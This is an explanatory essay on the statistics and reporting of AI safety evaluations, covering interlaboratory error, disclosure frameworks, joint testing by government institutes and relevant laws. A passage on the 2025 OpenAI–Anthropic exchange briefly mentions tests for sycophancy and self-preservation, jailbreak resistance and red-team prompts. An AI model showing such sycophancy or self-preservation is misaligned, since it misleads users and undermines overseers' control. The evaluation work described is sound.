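To compare two laboratories' results, you need the error in the difference between them. Each result has a variance of 5.89², so the difference has twice that variance and a standard deviation of √2 × 5.89, or 8.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 16 points, so if two laboratories test the same model and both meet the assumptions in the table, their results will differ by no more than that 95% of the time. Only a larger gap is good evidence of a real difference. Adding the two 11.5-point margins would give 23 points, which is too strict because both results are rarely that far off in opposite directions.

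ISO 5725 calls this 95% limit the reproducibility limit. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results, Part 6* (2003), an identical edition of the ISO text, derives it the same way and rounds 1.96 × √2 to 2.8 as a rule of thumb for non-statisticians. ISO 5725 covers only results on a continuous scale. A rate from 1,000 responses moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so the method is a reasonable approximation when the rate is 20% but not when it is near zero.

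The 16-point limit is also based on each laboratory drawing its own prompts. If both use the same ones, they share the error from the choice of prompts, and the limit falls to between 14 and 16 points. A buyer comparing two models can detect much smaller differences by having one laboratory test both on the same prompts, because a bias that adds the same number of points to both scores cancels. Miller recommends calculating the difference prompt by prompt, which also removes some of the sampling error. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of about 6 points is enough to tell them apart.

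### When a test finds no failures

The formula for sampling error doesn't work when a model records no failures in the test. With p at zero, the standard error is also zero, as if the laboratory had proved that the model never fails.

A better method is to look for the highest failure rate that could plausibly have given this result. If the true rate is f, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

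f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 trials, f is about 0.3%. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With the families of ten, the 1,000 prompts count as only 270 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1.1%. A laboratory has to take the correlation from other tests, because it can't tell from a run without failures whether failures come in groups. In the worst case, where all ten prompts in a family always give the same result, the bound is 3%.

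The scorer also makes mistakes. A scorer that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses would flag about 20 of 1,000 even if the model never failed. A laboratory can then report zero failures only after people have reviewed the flags and rejected them all. That review doesn't find unsafe responses that the scorer missed. If the scorer catches only 80% of unsafe responses, the bounds rise by a quarter, to about 0.4% for independent prompts and 1.4% for the families.

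The same reasoning applies to very low rates. MLCommons' top grade, for example, allows 12 violations in 12,000 prompts, or 0.1%. Even if the prompts were independent and the evaluator made no mistakes, the upper 95% bound on the true rate would be 0.16%. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 0.1%, a system could have at most six violations.

### A calculated interval and a required limit

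The 11.5 points are a calculated interval for how far off the result may be, given what the laboratory did. A tolerance, such as RCPI's 5 dB, is a limit that a standard sets in advance and the laboratory must meet.

A laboratory can calculate its interval correctly and still fail to meet the tolerance. If the standard allows an error of 5 points, a laboratory with an interval of 11.5 points can't reliably comply. Another laboratory could report an interval of 2.5 points by ignoring the clustering, the scorer's mistakes and its own bias. Its result would look more precise but be no more accurate. A standard should therefore specify which sources of error the interval must include, and separately limit how far a result may be from a reference value.

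A buyer might instead set a limit on the model's true unsafe rate, such as 30%. The result of 23.1% is below that limit, but with a standard error of 5.89 points, there is about a 12% chance that the true rate is above it, if the buyer knows nothing else about the model. To keep that risk at 5%, the buyer should accept only results up to 20.3%. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide to deciding whether an item meets a requirement, calls the gap between 20.3% and 30% a guard band.

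The guard band protects the buyer, but it also makes some models that meet the requirement fail the test. A model with a true rate of 22%, for example, would fail 61% of the time. If the standard deviation between laboratories fell from 5 points to 1, the buyer could accept results up to 24.6%, and the same model would fail only 21% of the time. Developers whose models meet the limit therefore have a reason to want better agreement between laboratories.

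### Choosing a tolerance from the decision

OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of a deviation. For an AI score, the drafter can start by asking how large a difference in the true rate would change somebody's decision.

Suppose a buyer compares scores from two laboratories and would pay more for a model that is at least 6 points safer. If the true rates are 20% and 26%, and each laboratory can be up to 3 points off, the worst case is that both report 23%. With any larger error, the results could come out in the wrong order. So the rule for comparing results from different laboratories is:

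tolerance ≤ smallest difference that matters ÷ 2

If the errors were independent, a somewhat wider tolerance would usually be enough. But a laboratory's bias can persist from test to test, just as a Wi-Fi card can always read 5 dB high, so the worst case can happen every time. As with RCPI, the standard also has to specify how often a result must be within the tolerance, and over which tests.

The drafter then has to check whether laboratories can meet the tolerance. For 95% of results to be within 3 points, the total standard error can be at most 3 ÷ 1.96, or 1.53 points. The laboratories in the example have a total standard error of 5.89 points. Suppose better instructions cut the standard deviation between them to 1 point. The remaining error could be at most √(1.53² − 1²), or 1.16 points. Getting it that low would take about 2,000 unrelated prompts, or 7,200 in families of ten. If that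 is too expensive, the drafter could set a tolerance of 10 points and tell buyers to ignore gaps of less than 20 points between laboratories, which would be honest but of little use to them.

Other decisions need different limits. A developer checking whether an update made its own model less safe needs repeatable results, but a constant bias does little harm. A regulator that sets a maximum unsafe rate needs results close to the reference value, because a laboratory whose results are always too low would let unsafe models through.

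A tolerance set as a fixed number of points is also too loose at low rates. With a tolerance of 3 points, a laboratory could report 0% for a model that fails 3% of the time. RCPI avoids this because its 5 dB tolerance is a factor of about 3.2 at any signal strength. For rare failures, a standard could require the reported rate to be within a factor of two of the reference value. It would also need a minimum number of prompts, because a small test might find no failures, and zero isn't within any factor of a positive rate.

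### A fine scale with a wide tolerance

Percentages reported to one decimal place, like RCPI codes, can have steps much finer than their tolerance. Suppose one laboratory reports 23.1% for one model and a second laboratory reports 24.3% for another. A leaderboard would rank the first model higher. But if the true rates differ by 1.2 points and each result has a standard error of 5.89 points, the laboratories will put the two models in the right order only 56% of the time.

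Real leaderboards can have this problem even without differences between laboratories. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that the results on several benchmarks for AI agents were consistent with no real difference between the models. Ordinary, non-Bayesian analyses don't show this uncertainty.

Coarser steps only partly solve the problem. If a standard rounded every rate to the nearest 10 points, 24.9% and 25.1% would appear as 20% and 30%. A standard can keep the decimal for comparisons within one laboratory, but it should forbid ranking models on results from different laboratories when the gap is smaller than the reproducibility limit.

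### What can serve as the true value

An engineer can check an RCPI reading against a known power, but harmful compliance has no equivalent known value. A standard therefore needs an accepted reference value, which is one that people agree to compare results with. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results, Part 1* (2003), which reproduces the 1994 edition of the ISO text, lists four possible sources for this value.

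| Source of the reference value | Possible equivalent for an AI score | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific principles | A program built to give unsafe responses to exactly 20% of prompts | Its responses may be easier to judge than a real model's |
| Experiments by a national or international organisation | A government institute's result for an anchor model | Depends on the institute's own scorer |
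| Joint experiments under a scientific or engineering group | A panel's agreed verdicts on a set of stored responses | Tests the scoring but not how a laboratory runs the model |
| The mean of a specified population of measurements | The average of many laboratories' results | Includes any mistake that the laboratories share |

The average of many laboratories' results may be the easiest to obtain, but the standard allows it only when the other three sources aren't available. An average can hide an error in the method itself. In the standard's example, a chemical test consistently fails to extract all the sulphur from a sample, so every laboratory's result is too low and comparing the results doesn't reveal the error. Similarly, if all laboratories used the scorer above without correcting for its mistakes, their average would be about 20% when the true rate is 23.1%. A laboratory that corrected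 for them would appear to be about 3 points too high.

The average is also uncertain when few laboratories take part. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that the 95% probability for these limits may be considerably off with fewer than 30 laboratories. If six laboratories' results had a standard deviation of 5 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 12 points, and the 16-point limit above would be just as uncertain.

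A panel's verdicts avoid the circularity of judging scorers by other scorers, but the panel has to agree. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the labels or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. Suppose fraud investigators agree that 200 of 1,000 stored responses are unsafe and 760 are safe, but are split on the other 40. The reference value could then be anywhere from 20% to 24%, so a tolerance of 1 point would make no sense. A majority vote would give a single number without removing the disagreement. The drafter could instead use the split cases to improve the definition, or leave them out and state that the reference value covers only clear cases.

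A standard could combine several of these sources. The program with a known unsafe rate would show whether a laboratory runs the test and counts correctly, and comparing its scorer's verdicts with the panel's would test the scorer on realistic responses. An anchor model would show how much the whole process differs between laboratories. Even if a laboratory passed all three checks, its result would be accurate only relative to the panel's definition of usable help with fraud.

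## Recording a result so that others can use it

To work out the error in a fraud score, a reader needs to know how many prompts the laboratory used, how it grouped them and how often its scorer was wrong. The score doesn't include these details, but a standard could require developers to publish them while still letting each developer choose its own test. Readers could then judge which scores are comparable, even without a common scale.

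### Disclosure in place of a common metric

Disclosing the makers' conversions to dBm was enough to make some Wi-Fi readings comparable. An engineer who had the conversions from Atheros and Cisco could put both makers' readings in dBm.

With disclosure, AI developers also don't have to agree on what counts as harmful, which is the hardest point to settle, and they can keep the tests they have already built.

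Developers have to report more than the name of the score. In its standard tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI checked only the model's final response. In what it calls "dynamic" conversations, it checked every response, and the "not_unsafe" score for those conversations is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. Suppose a model sends ten messages in each of 100 conversations, and 20 of the conversations each include one unsafe message, which is never the last. Then 98% of the messages are safe, 80% of the conversations have no unsafe messages, and 100% of the final responses are safe. All three figures are correct, so a reader needs to know which one the developer calculated.

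### What to disclose

The most detailed reporting rules are for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed 28 criteria for these reports. Its eight authors include staff of METR, Stanford and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and they consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society.

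STREAM's criteria cover the threat the test addresses, how the test was built and scored, how the model was set up, the results, a comparison such as human experts' scores, and the conclusions. Most give half a point for meeting a minimum and a full point for meeting further requirements. For example, if an AI model did the scoring, the developer gets half a point for naming it and the full point for also describing any changes made to it. The information must be in the developer's own report, so a link to the benchmark's original paper doesn't count. The points are for reporting only, so a developer can get full marks for describing a bad test clearly.

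*Evaluation Cards* (2026), by Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues in a research group called the EvalEval Coalition, provides a form for recording a test's design, preparation, execution, later upkeep and publication. They drew its fields from 52 papers and from interviews with people who run or use evaluations. Every field is optional because people have rarely filled in earlier forms of this kind, and the group's software collects what it can from existing databases.

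Each score on an Evaluation Card also has a five-level path: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH", the family is MATH, the composite is a collection by Artificial Analysis, the benchmark is MATH-500, the split is its advanced questions and the metric is accuracy. Another score labelled "MATH" could come from different questions, and the path would show this.

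Some facts about a test have to come from its designers. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and wrote a checklist for designers. They recommend that designers state which risks a test leaves out, justify any severity scale and call a result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability".

They also suggest estimating how often harmful exchanges would occur in real use:

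estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

Yu and colleagues list a refusal rate of 0.806 for Claude 3 Haiku on violence and extremism, which make up 0.79% of requests. The formula gives 0.0015, but their table has 0.0115. For sexual content, the formula gives 0.0090 and the table has 0.0012. With the corrected figures, sexual content is the more frequent problem, which reverses the table's order. Readers can find this mistake only because Yu and colleagues published the inputs as well as the results.

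The draft guidelines that NAAIMES built on come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name that NIST, NSA and CISA use in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The guidelines are voluntary and mainly for technical staff who test AI systems.

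Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft practice by practice. On reporting, the draft advises testers to share the details of the evaluation, consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It treats releasing transcripts, the full text of what the model received and produced, as an emerging practice.

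### Stating the uncertainty

For half a point, STREAM requires a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval with its level. The full point also requires the number of complete runs. But STREAM lets the tester choose the measure and doesn't list which errors it must include. In the fraud example, an interval of 2.5 points and one of 11.5 points could both earn full marks, although the 2.5-point interval leaves out most of the error.

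NIST's draft names two sources of error that add together: the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items. A companion NIST report explains how to calculate intervals from them. The draft also warns that the calculation may leave out the effects of prompt format and other conditions, so a record should list which sources of error its interval covers.

The Princeton University researchers wanted the draft to go further. In their own study of 14 models, they ran each task five times, and they recommend reporting how much each task's results varied. A developer can target repairs only if the model fails the same tasks on each run.

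Evaluation Cards address uncertainty mainly by comparing reports. The software flags cases where organisations used different settings or published different scores for the same model and test. These comparisons can reveal errors that a laboratory's own uncertainty interval leaves out, but only if at least two organisations have run the test.

Among the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. These typically came without confidence intervals.

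### What published reports leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three developers' spring 2025 reports with STREAM.

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form questions on biological risks | 8 of 22 |
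| Anthropic's Claude 4 | LAB-Bench, its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test. The developers left out different things. On a virology test that all three used, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. If we count the best report on each criterion, the three together at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight of those. None met the other seven, which include giving a sample question, describing the model's set-up in full and stating what results would have changed the conclusion.

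All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether developers follow it. Reed and colleagues also helped write STREAM, though they invited each company to dispute their findings. They chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so other developers' reports were probably worse. They think reporting has improved over time, but they haven't measured this.

Ghosh and colleagues looked at far more results, about 102,000 from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the temperature or the prompt template. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

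For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than Ghosh and colleagues' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, though these few repeated results may not be typical.

Where developers and outside testers had both reported results, the settings fields were filled in for 16.6% of the outside testers' results and 0.0% of the developers'. Some of these gaps may come from how the data was collected, since a setting that a developer published in a PDF might never have reached the databases.

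NIST's draft has mainly influenced other guidelines, such as the NAAIMES guide. NIST reported in February 2026 that the network's early consensus already reflected the draft. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on another draft, which covers how to measure how much AI systems improve what people can do. This evidence doesn't show how many testers follow the advice.

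### A sample record

The record below is for the fraud test. The model, laboratory and results are invented, and the main result uses the numbers from the earlier error calculation. NM stands for "not measured" and WH for "withheld".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Percentage of English fraud requests that get usable help in a single attempt (definition 1.0, full text attached) |
| Unit and direction | Percent; lower is safer |
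| Reference point | Bare model, through the developer's API; the developer declares no added instructions or filters |
| Model version | Model M 2.1, dated October 12, 2026 |
| Conditions | Temperature 1.0; no tools; free-text answers of up to 3,000 words; one attempt per request |
| Prompt set | Version 1.2, with 1,000 prompts in 100 families of ten, and 100 prompts for each type of fraud |
| Full text of the prompts | WH; Institute I has checked it against the definition |
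| Scorer | Judge J, dated September 1, 2026; rubric 1.1; verdicts of safe or unsafe |
| Scorer's errors | Catches 80% of unsafe responses and flags 2% of safe ones, based on human labels for 100 of each |
| Responses | 1,000 received, 200 flagged |
| Value | 23.1%, corrected for the scorer's errors |
| 95% interval | 16.0% to 30.2%, covering the choice of prompts, their families and the scorer's errors |
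| Complete runs | 1 |
| Spread between runs | NM |
| Spread between laboratories | NM |
| Anchor model | Model A, same prompts and scorer error rates: 250 flagged, 29.5% (21.8% to 37.2%) |
| Same test on the deployed product | NM |
| Tested by | Laboratory L, November 3 to 5, 2026; paid by the developer |

A reader can repeat the correction using the number of flagged responses and the scorer's error rates. The record lists the judge's version and the rubric's version separately because Khan and Hadfield-Menell found large differences between scorers that used the same judge. NAAIMES recommends checking an automatic scorer against human judgements on a representative sample, and the record gives the size of that sample.

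The interval leaves out differences between laboratories because Laboratory L doesn't know how large they are. Laboratory L records NM for the spread between laboratories so that readers know not to use the interval to compare its score with another laboratory's.

### Why a missing result needs its own code

A blank in the deployed product's row could mean that nobody ran the test, that the developer left out a result it disliked, or that somebody forgot to fill in the row. A zero would be worse, because 0% is the best possible score on this scale. RCPI reserves a separate code, 255, for unavailable measurements so that they aren't mistaken for real ones.

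Missing results can also distort averages. Suppose a model has unsafe rates of 4% for fraud and 6% for privacy, and nobody has tested it on malware. Software that reads the blank as zero will report an average of 3.3%, while software that leaves malware out will report 5%. If the true malware rate is 20%, the average should be 10%, so a developer could improve its reported average by skipping its weakest category. With an NM in the malware row, readers can see that the average is incomplete, but the standard also has to fix the list of rows so that the developer can't delete that row.

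A withheld result should have a different code, because the laboratory has the number and somebody else could check it. A third code could mark tests that don't apply, such as an image test for a text-only model.

Individual responses can go missing too. If 50 of the 1,000 requests had timed out, counting them as safe would give a flagged rate of 20%, while leaving them out would give 21.1%, so the record includes the number of responses received.

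STREAM has a similar rule in a few places. Developers can get credit for saying that they didn't test the model under other conditions, or didn't check the automatic scorer, if they explain why. This rewards disclosure, but a developer could skip the scorer check every time, give a reason, and get full marks for that item without ever learning how accurate its scorer was.

### Deadlines, leaked questions and dangerous detail

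Developers often prepare these reports under commercial pressure. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a developer can meet many of their criteria in a few sentences about work it has already done, and they provide a three-page template. This is convincing for facts that the testing software could record automatically, such as the temperature or the number of prompts, but less so for extra runs or human labels, which take time and money. STREAM also requires developers to state how long their staff had to consider the results before release, so readers could at least see whether the schedule was rushed.

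Publishing test questions can ruin a test, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. STREAM requires only one sample question and answer per test. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example carries much less of this risk than publishing the whole test. A sample question would have helped with Anthropic's private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, since readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only recall.

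But readers can't judge the other 32 questions from one example. They could judge them from transcripts, but releasing those would normally reveal the questions. A laboratory with a private test could publish a verdict for each numbered prompt and give the prompts themselves only to an outside reviewer.

Some details could help an attacker, such as a question about modifying a virus or a method of getting past a model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues let developers black out the dangerous parts of a sample question. Developers can give other sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the report. They then lose no points for leaving the details out.

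This is a good answer to the safety objection, but its value depends on what the institute confirms. Confirming only that it received a file doesn't tell readers whether the test was sound, so its statement should specify what it checked, as it does for the prompts in the sample record. Outsiders still can't use withheld details to compare two scores, but if both developers sent their details to the same institute, it could compare the tests and publish whether they match.

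### Complete records that can't be compared

SecureBio's virology test, which all three developers used, shows the limits of disclosure. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59%, and stated that the models had to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% on this version and o1 scored 35%.

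A reader who knows both formats can tell that 59% and 44% aren't comparable, but can't convert one score to the other with a formula. Two models that both scored 59% in one format scored 44% and 35% in the other. The easier version may have reached the limit of what it can distinguish, and the two versions had slightly different questions.

Disclosure works best when readers can calculate the remaining difference between results. If two laboratories use the same definition and prompts but different judges, and both publish their judges' error rates for the model being tested, a reader can correct both scores. But if their rubrics define "unsafe" differently, the error rates won't make the scores comparable, because each judge may be applying its own rubric perfectly.

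Sharing the responses would help more than describing the scorer, because other people could then rescore them, as in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study. If developers gave their responses to one laboratory, it could score them all with the same rubric, even if the developers never agreed on one. The laboratory still couldn't correct for differences between the prompts, since one developer might have asked much harder questions than another. To find out which of two models gives less help with fraud, somebody would have to run both on the same prompts.

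## Checking reported scores and keeping the test valid

A complete record shows how a laboratory got its score, but not whether another laboratory would get the same one. To find out, several laboratories have to measure the same models and compare their results.

### A trial with eight laboratories

An organiser, such as a government institute, first chooses models that nobody will change during the trial. Models with open weights are easiest to keep unchanged, because every laboratory can store the same files and check that its copy is identical. The organiser needs at least two models, one with a low unsafe rate and one with a high rate, because a laboratory's results can be accurate at one end of the scale but not at the other. Each laboratory runs the test and submits its results before it sees anyone else's.

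Suppose eight laboratories run the fraud test on one of these models with the same 1,000 prompts. The reference value is 20%, and the standard allows an error of 3 percentage points.

| Laboratory | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | 19% | 21% | 20% | 22% | 18% | 20% | 27% | 21% |

Laboratory G's score is 7 points too high, so it has to find the cause. It could start by scoring stored responses that a panel of people has already judged. If G's verdicts match the panel's, the scorer is working, and the fault lies in how G ran the model or processed its output. G can then compare its settings and logs with those of a laboratory that passed. The organiser should also reread the procedure, because if G misread an instruction, other laboratories may too.

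The standard deviation of the eight results is 2.7 points, or 1.3 points without G. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs. Suppose each result is the average of two runs, and repeated runs at one laboratory have a standard deviation of 1 point. The method in ISO 5725 subtracts that part:

variance between laboratories = variance of the results − (variance between runs ÷ number of runs)

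For the seven laboratories that passed, this gives 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, a standard deviation of about 1.1 points.

Repeated runs can vary far more than this. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at a temperature of 0. In another benchmark from the same research group, the measured gap between two set-ups varied by a median of 14.4 percentage points across identical re-runs. A laboratory whose results varied this much couldn't detect a bias of 3 points, so a standard should require a repeatability test first.

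### Three exercises by government institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the closest real trial. In October and November 2024, institutes in Singapore, the UK and the US tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

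| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before debugging | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, Singapore and the US gave the model the same eight worked examples, yet their first results were the furthest apart. The three institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and how long a response could be. Fixing both cut the standard deviation between the institutes' results from 3.4 points to 0.9.

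The differences on SQuAD2.0 were deliberate. The US institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its prompts, while the other two gave basic instructions. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, close to the 5 points assumed for the fraud test. The UK and US institutes reported margins of 0.4 and 0.3 points, although their scores were 9.4 points apart. A laboratory's own margin can leave out most of the disagreement with other laboratories.

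This pilot had no reference value or tolerance, and the institutes corrected their results after seeing each other's. Comparing results is a good way to find bugs, but the agreement afterwards isn't independent evidence of accuracy, because a laboratory may stop looking for mistakes once its score matches the others'. GSM8K was also nearly too easy for the model, which left little room for scores to differ.

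The network's second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third covered AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. It had two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

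For the first part, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two AI judges assessed what the agents did, and people from the participating institutes labelled the same records. These people could look up the judges' verdicts, but the main labelling sheet omitted the verdicts to avoid influencing them. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. One judge disagreed with the human labels in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so a single correction for leniency would not have worked.

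The human annotators also disagreed, for example about whether an agent could safely send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some annotators always chose pass or fail, while others marked difficult cases "NA". This affects the score because NA cases still count in the total number of tasks.

The pass rate also mixed safety with ability. In some tasks, an agent failed if it couldn't use the tools, and in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. An agent that used tools badly could therefore get a low safety score without doing anything harmful.

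Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, so this part of the exercise can't show how much results differ when each institute runs the agents itself. In the cybersecurity part, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran their own tests, agreeing on a common set-up and then each varying different settings. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Raising the temperature lowered one model's success rate, while changing the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off. These findings help a drafter decide which settings to fix and how many repeats to require, at least for tests like these.

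### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some safeguards so that the tests could run. Anthropic looked for problems such as sycophancy, self-preservation and support for misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models resisted jailbreaks better than ordinary chat models such as GPT-4.1.

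The exchange showed how a scorer can distort a comparison. OpenAI (2025) tested jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the responses, OpenAI concluded that most of this gap came from errors by its automatic grader. The grader often marked a response as a failure when the model redirected the user instead of refusing bluntly, and this happened more often with the Claude models.

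OpenAI's scoring method probably made these errors worse. The main measure covers only the tenth of jailbreak attempts that the grader rates most harmful, so a safe response wrongly rated as harmful is likely to count. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 20 safe responses about a third of the time.

The prompts could also favour one side. In a test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that its red-teamers had found by attacking OpenAI's own models. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than o3, as OpenAI had expected because of how the prompts were found.

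The companies didn't run the same test on the same models, so nobody can calculate how much of a difference in scores comes from the company doing the testing. In a future exchange, they could measure this with little extra work if each company ran the same set of prompts, with the same scorer, on all the models.

### Accreditation and proficiency testing

In other industries, a buyer rarely has to organise a trial to find out whether a laboratory is competent, because an accreditation body assesses the laboratory and confirms that it can carry out particular tests. The body usually assesses it against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The standard requires a laboratory to be impartial, employ competent staff, check that its methods work and evaluate its measurement uncertainty. The laboratory must also compare its results with those of other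 laboratories where possible and appropriate.

Proficiency testing is a regular programme of such comparisons, and ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisations that run it. Organisers often report each result as a z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable

By a common convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 requires action. If the organiser treats the fraud test's tolerance of 3 points as two standard deviations, the acceptable standard deviation is 1.5 points. Laboratory G's z-score is then 7 ÷ 1.5, or about 4.7.

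Neither standard is specific to AI, but an accreditation body could still assess a laboratory that runs the fraud test. The body would need a written method, a reference value and enough laboratories to compare. Accreditation covers only the tests named in its scope, so accreditation for the fraud test wouldn't show that a laboratory is competent at testing agents. It also wouldn't prove that the fraud test measures anything useful.

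For now, the debate about outside testers is mostly about access and independence. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluators who work inside them. The signatories also ask that these evaluators have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They want several organisations to test each company's models and report where their conclusions differ.

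These conditions protect evaluators from pressure, but an independent evaluator can still be wrong by 7 points. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also considers how to make the results useful now that companies have promised access. Proficiency testing would help because it tests the evaluator's accuracy.

### What the laws require

Laws and codes could make developers take part. The main ones in the US and Europe already cover evaluations, but none sets a safety metric or a limit on measurement error.

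| Rule | What it requires of evaluations | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A published account of how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, with summaries of the results | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | A published safety framework | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A published framework and summaries of risk assessments | Yes, from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Evaluations that are valid and reproducible | Not an annual audit like Illinois's |

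California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets them choose the thresholds. It also requires them to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. If a standard for safety scores existed, a developer would have to consider it, but could still explain that it used something else.

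Illinois goes further. Its act requires a framework that covers risk assessment, cybersecurity and third-party evaluations, among other subjects, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*. Under the act, a developer must publish a report before releasing a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the summaries must be machine-readable, so that claims about models are easier to verify.

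Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. These begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. The act has detailed rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, so an auditor could confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised without checking whether the scores were right. If the developer promised in its framework that its results would be within 3 points of an institute's, the auditor could check them against that limit.

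The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating measurement. As NAAIMES notes, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is correct for the conditions of the test, and external validity means that it holds outside them. The code is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Testing reproducibility requires a numerical limit on how far apart results can be. Without one, nobody can tell whether the first GSM8K results from Singapore and the US, which were 6.5 points apart, were close enough.

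Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the US federal government's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary.

### Developers' reasons for and against a binding standard

Developers have given reasons to support shared methods. After the 2025 exchange, OpenAI wrote that more standardisation and common testing software would make such exercises easier, and that AI companies should hold each other accountable. Anthropic wanted to help "establish production-ready best practices", according to PYMNTS. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that both companies have since expanded their work with outside evaluators.

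Developers that support outside evaluation may still oppose a binding limit on error, and OpenAI's description of the exchange contains three arguments they could use. The first is that the comparison could be unfair. OpenAI knew its own models far better than Anthropic's and had different access to them, so it didn't aim for an exact comparison. A standard could partly address this by letting each developer recommend settings for its own model, within limits that apply to everyone.

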